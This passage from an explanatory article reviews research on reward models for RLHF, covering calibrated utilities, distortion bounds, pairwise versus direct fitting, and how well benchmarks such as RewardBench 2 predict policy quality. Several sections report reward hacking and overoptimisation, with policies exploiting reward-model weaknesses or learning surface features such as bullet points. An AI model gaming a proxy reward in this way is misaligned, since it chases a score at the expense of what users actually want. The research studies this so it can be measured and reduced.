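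They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their published results, between each accuracy measure and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the largest gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Policy | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, standard | Gain lost, harm-aware |
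|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama models and made little difference to the correlations for the other two. Shang and colleagues report that the correlations stayed below 0.4 even with the adjustment. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero, so the evidence for the new measure is weak. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as the theory would suggest, didn't consistently help. Measuring either kind of accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

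The effect of one reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, depended heavily on the policy. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo but the worst result for each of the other three policies. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its original version. The reward model's standard accuracy was 83%, the sixth highest, and its harm-aware accuracy did not clearly predict these poor results either.

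### Partial credit

The theory also applies to rewards that a program can check. Shang and colleagues added two formatting instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both.

When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Such failures are likely when full successes are rare. If 1% of responses follow both instructions, a group of 96, the size used here, contains no success 38% of the time and then provides no training signal. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to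 work well.

Shang and colleagues also found that, for some pairs of instructions of unequal difficulty, the policy learned quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. They cite work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues on problems that the starting policy almost never solves. On those problems, beginning with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using them from the start.

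### Neither the top choice nor the order alone

These results give some support to focusing a reward model on the best responses. The order of two responses matters little if both score below the policy's average, and scoring a mediocre response as if it were bad can speed up learning. But a policy seldom produces the best response at the start of training. It usually has to improve through intermediate responses, so the reward model must distinguish between those too.

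Ranking the responses correctly is not enough either. The true reward ranks them perfectly in the five-response example, but the policy trained on it still stalls. Even with a perfect ranking, the policy can learn very slowly if the differences between rewards are tiny.

The theory behind these conclusions is much simpler than real training. Shang and colleagues analyse a single prompt and linear softmax policies, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. Razin and colleagues' second and third theorems give every response its own independent logit. Both analyses use exact gradients, which take every possible response into account at each step. In a small simulation by Shang and colleagues, the policy also stalled when it learned from sampled responses. The partial-credit experiment shows that real language models can get stuck in a similar way, but the policies in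 both papers' experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters.

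## When the size of a preference matters

The gaps between a reward model's scores affect how quickly a policy learns, but developers may also want accurate gaps for other reasons. Calibrated utilities, whose differences match differences in true reward, support decisions that a correct ranking alone can't. But they are harder to learn, and some researchers doubt that utilities mean anything beyond the order they give to responses.

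### Four uses for utilities

A policy is a lottery over responses, so comparing two policies means comparing averages. Suppose one policy always gives a dull but safe answer with a true reward of 6. Another gives an excellent answer worth 9 in 70% of cases and makes something up in the other 30%. If an invented answer is worth 0, the second policy averages 6.3 and is better. If it is worth −3, the average is 5.4 and the first policy is better. The order of the three answers is the same either way, and so is the second policy's win rate of 70%. Only the utilities show which policy to release. (Model 3, which had the right order, misjudged a lottery for the same reason.)

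Many developers also add up rewards for separate qualities. Suppose response X scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, while Y scores 1 for each, so X wins 3 to 2. If the accuracy scores had been 1.5 and 1, X would still score higher for accuracy, but Y would win 2 to 1.5. A developer can change the weight on accuracy to correct scores that are all too large or too small by the same factor, but no weight can correct scores that exaggerate some differences and understate others.

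The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined. This is harmless when a developer adds rewards for one prompt or compares policies on the same prompts, because the constant shifts every candidate equally. But it can cause errors when the system has to decide whether its best response is good enough to return. Suppose a response must have a true reward of at least 5. The best available answer to a history question is worth 8, and the best answer to a legal question is worth 2. A reward model that subtracts 4 from every history answer and adds 5 to every legal one has the same loss as a perfect model. It still picks the best answer to each question, but it scores them 4 and 7, so the system withholds the good answer and returns the bad one. A real network's constants won't be random, but the loss doesn't push them towards the right values.

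Dividing effort between prompts raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer can draw extra samples for only one of the two questions, and that they would raise the best history answer from 8 to 9 or the best legal answer from 2 to 5. The legal question gains more, but the developer couldn't tell that from a correct ranking within each prompt. Bradley-Terry scores would show it, because the constant cancels when the developer subtracts one score from another on the same prompt. But the constant matters again if the aim is to bring as many answers as possible up to the standard of 5. If the current best answers had Bradley-Terry scores of 4 for the history question and 7 for the legal question, the developer would give the extra samples to the history question, whose answer was already good enough.

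### Counting votes and averaging utilities

Utilities also matter when users want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the others, that information may determine whether they can afford college. The table gives illustrative numbers for such a case. A response's average win rate is the average of its chances of beating each of the other two.

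| Response | Utility, high-income (70% of users) | Utility, low-income (30%) | Average utility | Average win rate, no errors | Average win rate, Bradley-Terry errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 70% | 62% |
| B: general advice and grants | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 65% | 74% |
| C: grants only | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 15% | 14% |

Response B has the highest average utility. But if labellers always choose the response they like better, 70% of them choose A over B, and A also has the highest average win rate. Labellers in the majority each prefer A by 1 point and those in the minority each prefer B by 7 points, but every labeller's choice counts equally.

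As in the earlier example of cyclic preferences, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks the responses by this average win rate, which is called the Borda score or Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for labels that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they received.

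They also show that a response's Borda count is its average quantile across people's individual rankings. In the example, low-income students rank B two places above A, and high-income students rank B one place below A. Weighting these gaps by group size gives 0.6 places in favour of B and 0.7 in favour of A. The same calculation with utilities gives 2.1 points in favour of B and 0.7 in favour of A.

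The last column shows what happens if labellers make Bradley-Terry errors. High-income students then choose A over B only 73% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while low-income students almost always choose B. B now comes first because, as with a single labeller, how often people make mistakes shows how strong their preferences are.

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average utility under mild conditions. When some responses divide people more than others, the two orders can differ even if, in every pair, most labellers choose the response with the higher average utility. If labellers make no errors, no method can always recover the order of average utilities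 from their comparisons, however many there are.

Fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the averages if the ratings are true utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, either by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last under the Borda count or by exaggerating their ratings.

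If the assistant knows which group a student belongs to, it can choose the best response from that group's ranking alone, without utilities. It can give A to high-income students and B to low-income ones, for an average of 6.9, which is higher than any single response achieves.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out the worst case. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses the better of two responses with Bradley-Terry probability σ(s · difference in utility), where a larger s means fewer errors. At s = 5, a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time.

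The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the worst possible population and unlimited data. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than

D = (s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

if each user provides only one comparison. D is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10.

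Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose s is 5, and 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but each of its members shifts the vote only about 39 times as far, because the logistic function flattens out. The majority is 39 times as large, so the two groups cancel out and the vote splits evenly between every pair of responses. A's average utility is 0.025 and that of every other response is just under 0.01, but the comparisons don't show this difference. With many responses, any method will almost always choose one of the others and get about 40% of the achievable utility.

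With several comparisons from each user, a method might detect that the same few people always choose A. For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound only for methods that don't favour a response that loses to every other response. Both methods in the table below meet this condition.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
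| Bradley-Terry reward model and reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation | At least about s for large s, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning, the method from Munos and colleagues that looks for a policy no other policy beats, therefore has the best possible guarantee. The guarantee holds because the policy it finds wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

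The exponential loss arises when labellers compare responses that the policy can't use. Suppose A and B are almost always compared with C and almost never with each other. All but one in 5,000 users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the remaining user values B at 1 and the other two at 0. With s = 10, B beats C slightly more often than A does, because that one user's votes outweigh the majority's rare errors. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. If the reference policy hardly ever writes C, a limit on KL divergence leaves the trained policy with only A and B, and it produces B because B has the higher score.

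This example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any given s for some ways of choosing pairs. Gölz and colleagues point out that public chatbot leaderboards also fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, so the top-ranked chatbot may not give users the highest average utility.

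Real losses may be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees as utilities. Their methods received one simulated, error-free comparison per person, so D was infinite. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, so the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility.

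Choosing a coffee at random gave a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A version that used each person's group memberships reduced the worst distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this version achieves the bound D for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give them, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

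The gains and losses in this experiment were limited because every policy had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from a random choice. In a second study, a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the version with group information.

### The case against utilities

The results on distortion assume that users have utilities. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare responses. Any information in the scores beyond the order of the responses comes from an assumption about noise in the comparisons. If labellers are more careful with legal questions than with poems, the same difference in quality will produce a larger gap in scores for the legal questions.

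Averaging utility over people also assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone. Gölz and colleagues give all users the same s, so a person who makes few mistakes looks the same as one who cares a great deal. Their bounds would mean something different if s measured attention rather than the strength of preferences.

Learning utilities can also require a lot of data. Sriraman and Block point out that the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the range of rewards, because lopsided votes give little information about the size of a gap. Measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 38 votes if the gap is 2, about 600 if it is 5, and about 88,000 if it is 10. Learning only which response is better gets easier as the gap grows, and at a gap of 10 a single vote is nearly always right.

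Intermediate responses reduce the number of votes needed. If nine other responses divide the gap of 10 into steps of 1, about 200 votes per step, or 2,000 in total, give the same precision for the whole gap. This works only if the gaps add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Asking labellers directly how much better one response is, as Whitfill and Slocum did with prices, avoids the exponential growth in votes but relies on people being able to answer consistently.

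### When the goal is win rate

The objection is strongest when a developer only wants users to prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) define a response's "calibrated reward" as the chance that it beats a random response from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. Without ties, this chance is the response's quantile. This third meaning of "calibrated" is unrelated to calibrated utilities.

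A policy's win rate against the reference policy is the average of these quantiles, as it was for best-of-n, so when the goal is a high win rate, a response's quantile is its utility. A developer who can rank responses correctly can calculate it from samples. In the first example of three responses, with scores of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the calibrated rewards are 0.35, 0.825 and 0.975. They would be the same if the best response had a score of 300 instead of 3. Using them as the reward in KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives the highest win rate for a given penalty.

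On this view, the reward model in the college example correctly ranked A first. The Borda count averages a response's quantile in each person's own ranking, and A wins more comparisons when labellers make no errors. Whether B should come first depends on whether the developer cares about votes or average benefit.

Balashankar and colleagues add a step for systems that select among several samples after training. Their method estimates each response's quantile, transforms it to suit the selection procedure, and trains the policy on the result. For instance, if users get the best of n samples, an occasional excellent response is worth more than a slight improvement in the typical one. The worst samples matter most when an attacker will sample repeatedly and keep the most harmful response. So even a developer who cares only about win rate may need to choose the spacing of the rewards, but would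 base it on the selection procedure rather than on anyone's utilities.

The method was tested on summarisation and helpfulness with best-of-n selection, and on harmlessness with an attacker choosing the worst of n responses. It improved win rates after selection by up to 3–8% over other training methods.

Quantiles don't help decide whether to return an answer. If every available answer to a legal question is wrong, the least bad one still has a quantile close to 1.

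### Learning from numbers instead of comparisons

A developer who has numerical ratings, or scores from a program that checks answers, can fit each number directly or fit the differences between responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare these methods when both use squared error. They assume that a reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt, for example on its difficulty. Taking differences removes the offset.

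This can be a large advantage. Suppose the reward is a feature with weight 1, plus an offset of 3 that the model can't represent. The feature equals 1 in 98% of responses and 2 in the rest. Fitting the rewards directly attributes most of the offset to the feature and estimates its weight at about 3.9. Fitting differences gives the correct weight. But the feature differs in only 4% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the other 96% give no information about the weight. If there is no offset, every reward is informative, and fitting the rewards directly is more efficient.

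The bounds that Lee and colleagues prove for linear models reflect this trade-off. With N labelled responses in total, the squared error in predicting how responses to a prompt differ is at most on the order of

direct: offset terms + σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²

differences: σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, R is the largest possible reward and d is the number of features. The number of independent directions in which responses to the same prompt can vary is d′, which is never larger than d. α is large when a few unusual responses contain most of the information, and α′ is large when a few unusual pairs do. In the example, α is 1.9 and α′ is 5.1. Other sets of features reverse the comparison, so neither method is better for all linear models. For a finite list of candidate models, the bound for differences has no offset term and depends less on R.

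In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each, direct fitting did better when there was no offset, and fitting differences did better when the offset was large. Lee and colleagues then generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 real prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They trained linear models on 800 of the prompts to predict these scores, then used the linear models to pick responses to the other 200. With 64 or more labelled responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret than direct fitting for all three reward models. With 512, regret was lower by 10%, 13% and 24%. Few developers label that many responses to one prompt by hand, but a program or another reward model can do it easily.

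These tests measure only how well a model compares responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so fitting differences can't determine that constant, and neither can the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is good enough therefore can't rely on fitting differences alone.

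### Several ratings, or a distribution of ratings

Another approach is to train on comparisons and ratings together. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), earlier reward models such as HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) mostly kept the Bradley-Terry loss and improved the data or the model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* adds a second output to the network, and the two outputs share all the earlier layers. One learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other is trained with squared error to predict ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity.

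Joint training on 40,000 comparisons and a smaller set of human ratings raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model's comparison output from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The attribute output of a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 66.0% to 79.9%. Some of the gain may come from the extra data, because each jointly trained model was trained on both datasets and each baseline on only one.

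Joint training also reduced overoptimisation. In a test with PPO, the true reward of a policy trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model rose slowly and then fell, while that of a policy trained on the joint model kept rising. The comparison output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute ratings, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the features that the two outputs share. When the researchers trained the two reward models separately and combined their scores, best-of-n gave worse results than with the comparison model alone.

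A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, where some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that predicted a distribution did so for 32% of them when responses were compared by average score, but for only 13% when they were compared by the 1st percentile, which is low for responses that divide the labellers. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either measure, against 68% for the ordinary model.

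The ordinal reward model of 2026 predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the average rating as the response's score. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher, so ordinary comparisons are enough to train the model. But these comparisons don't establish what a 7 means. The researchers therefore labelled responses as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to put its probability on ratings of 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones.

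These labels improved the absolute scores. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The average result on four benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt barely changed, from 74.2% without the labels to 73.9% with them. Such benchmarks can't show whether a reward model accurately scores how good an answer is in absolute terms.

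*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also includes a role-playing test with five to ten responses to each question. The highest-scoring response was good in 51% of cases with a Bradley-Terry model, 54% with the ordinal model and 56% with the ordinal model trained on quality labels. Even with quality labels, it was bad in about 41% of cases. A system could withhold those bad responses only if a low score meant the same thing for every prompt.

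## Which reward-model scores predict the quality of the policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and labelled responses, because training a policy with every candidate and keeping the best policy would cost too much. Some benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the best response the highest score, and others measure how often it orders a pair of responses correctly. If one kind of score predicted policy quality much better, developers would have a practical reason to prefer the target it measures.

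Researchers test a benchmark's predictions in three steps.

1. Score a group of reward models on the benchmark.
2. Use each reward model to select responses or train a policy, keeping everything else the same.
3. Measure the quality of the results and correlate it with the benchmark scores.

These studies report either a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranks.

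Such studies have several weaknesses. Training is expensive, so most cover few policies. A Pearson correlation of 0.77 across nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, while 0.87 across 113 reward models narrows the range to 0.82 to 0.91. Many studies replace human judges with another model, which may make the same mistakes as the reward models. Most also train only one starting policy, although Razin and colleagues found that different policies learned best from different reward models. The correlation also depends on which reward models a study includes. A few very bad ones can produce a high correlation even if the scores are useless for choosing between good ones.

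### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by training the same network on data with different shares of the labels swapped. Each model served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much true reward a policy gained when optimized against the imperfect model, as a share of what it gained when optimized against the true reward. The policy regret is one minus this share.

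Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated with the share of true reward gained. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. However, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different amounts of regret.

Accuracy would be enough if each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. When a policy's average score rises, the share of that rise that is real would then be

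sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

This is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues solved for the relation numerically, but it has this closed form. Their results included clear exceptions. True reward hardly fell under stronger selection when it came from the model trained on unaltered labels, but when it came from a model trained with 15% of the labels swapped, strong selection by nearly all the other models lowered it, even at similar accuracy. Pairwise accuracy therefore didn't show how prone a reward model was to overoptimisation.

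*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did, as judged by separate, highly accurate models. The paper attributes this to more balanced and stable training, based on how KL divergence changed. The finding is good evidence that accuracy on a test set isn't enough to ensure a good policy, but weaker evidence that accuracy does harm. Even if accuracy had no effect on policy quality, the most accurate of ten reward models would produce the best policy only one time in ten.

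### Which test responses are most informative

Wen and colleagues also changed the test set to see what improved its predictions of policy quality. They concluded that the test responses don't need to come from the policy the reward model will train. Of the five sources of responses they tried, that policy gave the highest correlation for PPO, at 0.65, but the lowest for best-of-n, at 0.64.

The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. The paper sorted responses by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of an excellent and a middling response best predicted PPO results, while accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results. The paper suggests that PPO moved the policy further than best-of-n did, which made accuracy among high-quality responses more important.

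That explanation fits the argument for concentrating on the best responses, but the best-of-n result does not. With n = 1,280, selection depends mainly on the top 0.1% of scores, yet pairs from the lower half of the ranking were more informative. This may be because the reward models differed only in how many labels had been swapped. A model with more swapped labels probably makes more mistakes on responses of every quality, so its accuracy on ordinary responses can also indicate its accuracy on the best ones.

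The choice of prompts mattered too, at least for best-of-n. Reward-model accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with results on coding prompts, but only 0.24 with results on mathematics. For PPO, accuracy in the same category was often no better a predictor of results than accuracy in other categories, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects results on other kinds.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was usually better than adding prompts. But ranking more responses takes more comparisons. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons instead, the advantage faded quickly for best-of-n under a small budget and was not significant for PPO.

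### Three targets on the same reward models

Wen and colleagues had five responses per prompt, so they could calculate measures of all three targets on the same reward models and data. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the share of true reward gained.

| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gained by picking the top-scoring response of five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
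| True rank of the top-scoring response | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation between scores and true rewards | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first five measures are practically tied, since each figure varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 when the researchers drew new responses. The measure in the first row had an advantage for best-of-n because it is calculated the same way as the outcome, but with n = 5 instead of 1,280. It still predicted no better than Kendall's tau, which takes the whole ranking into account.

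Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, predicted policy quality poorly. This isn't evidence against learning utilities, because a model that orders every pair correctly but predicts only a 60% preference each time has a large calibration error, yet best-of-n would work perfectly with it. The Pearson correlation is a better test of utilities, because it is highest when differences in score are proportional to differences in true reward. It predicted policy quality as well as the measures of order did, but no better.

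This comparison can't show that the choice of measure never matters. If the models with fewer swapped labels were better at everything, the measures had little chance to give different results. Probably none of the ten models resembles Model 1, which ranked the best response first but the other four in reverse order. Gui and colleagues used a more varied group of public reward models and also found no reliable difference between a measure of the top responses and average rank accuracy in predicting where a limit on n would help.

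### Policies judged by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge policies trained with nine public reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored them with each reward model. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a rejected response from a random place in that reward model's ranking. They then trained the Llama model separately on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and put the nine policies on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes on anonymous answers.

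The best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the original Llama model, which had a rating of 1178. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the worst policy, while one with 8 billion produced the second-best.

The researchers compared these ratings with the 12 measures that make up the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Seven of the measures used 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The other five used the 2,555 prompts with checkable answers that Gui and colleagues later used to test best-of-n.

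Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Measures of confidence predicted less well. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value, but they compared rankings of the 20 language models, so they are not evidence of whether a reward model should rank all the responses to a prompt correctly.

On the checkable prompts, pairwise accuracy and the closely related AUC predicted the ratings better than three measures of best-of-k selection. Frick and colleagues suggest that best-of-k measures might be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimisation than DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses. But every preferred response in that set was a reward model's top choice among 16, so the experiment was a fair test of best-of-k measures.

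The researchers also predicted policy quality better when they scored each reward model mainly by the categories of prompts where it did worst, rather than by its average across categories. The correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They think this is because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any category. However, with nine policies and so many combinations of measure and category, some high correlations would appear by chance.

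RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same ratings. RewardBench also measures pairwise accuracy, so the difference must come from the prompts, responses and labels.

### Tests that require the best response

*RMB*, a benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), has a pairwise test and a best-of-n test. Its prompts come from real users, its responses from 14 language models and its quality labels from GPT-4. Each best-of-n item has one winning response and at least two losing ones, and a reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above all the others. This is harder than judging pairs, and scores were 17.5% lower on average.

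Zhou and colleagues then had the reward models choose among five responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The best-of-n test generally predicted the quality of these choices better than the pairwise test did. Since both tests used the same prompts and labels, this is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of measure can matter. But choosing among five responses closely resembles the best-of-n test, and they trained no policies by reinforcement learning. The two tests ranked the reward models almost identically for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for harmlessness was only 0.65, so there was more room there for one test to predict quality better than the other.

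RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five categories, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two responses. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

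The Ties category has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. If red scores 5, green 2 and brown 1, both correct colours outscore brown, but red is 3 points above green while green is only 1 point above brown. If red scored 2.2, the gap between red and green would shrink to 0.2, and the model would meet both requirements. Training with the original scores would push the policy to answer "red" every time without making its answers more correct.

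Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark's predictions by using 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks. Scores in the factual category predicted results best, and scores in the mathematics category were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

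All the responses came from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that choosing among them barely tested the reward model. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for a stronger model on the same tasks.

It is also unclear how much of this success comes from requiring the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues published scores on several benchmarks for 17 of their reward models. Across all 17, scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.91 with best-of-16 results, and scores on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, have a correlation of 0.95. Without three deliberately bad reward models, the correlations are 0.65 and 0.43. With so few reward models, neither comparison shows that one benchmark predicts better than the other. Scores on the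 two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 with each other.

### When a better score stops helping

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy and its training. The last two columns show averages over different sets of benchmark tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

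| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on swapped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points produced policies of nearly equal quality. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. All nine policies came close to or slightly exceeded the 60.3 achieved by a Tulu model trained with DPO. However, the reward model with the lowest score made the policy much worse, so a very low score was still a useful warning sign.

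The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 selection, but they barely improved the Tulu policy in PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this failure. Lowering the KL penalty didn't help. These reward models were good at choosing among Tulu's own responses, so misjudging the policy's initial responses can't fully explain why they failed in PPO.

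Across 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model and to −0.72 without the three trained on swapped labels. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but among the others, the highest-scoring ones were a poor match for this policy.

The experiment's claim about lineage rests on only one starting policy and three reward models from one other lineage. The researchers also reported only the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. Two reward models that appear equally good here might therefore differ in how soon they lead to overoptimisation.

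Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the reward model itself. Other researchers have tried to improve the measurement with reward variance and harm-aware accuracy, but how well these predicted quality varied greatly between policies.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, Qwen3-14B chose the response people preferred 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. They were just as close on two other benchmarks. When the researchers trained a policy with each model, both policies' rewards rose steadily. But the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent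 tests, while the other kept improving.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with a reference explanation. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer but cites that answer's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with a reward model that favors bullet points can learn to write them without becoming more sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

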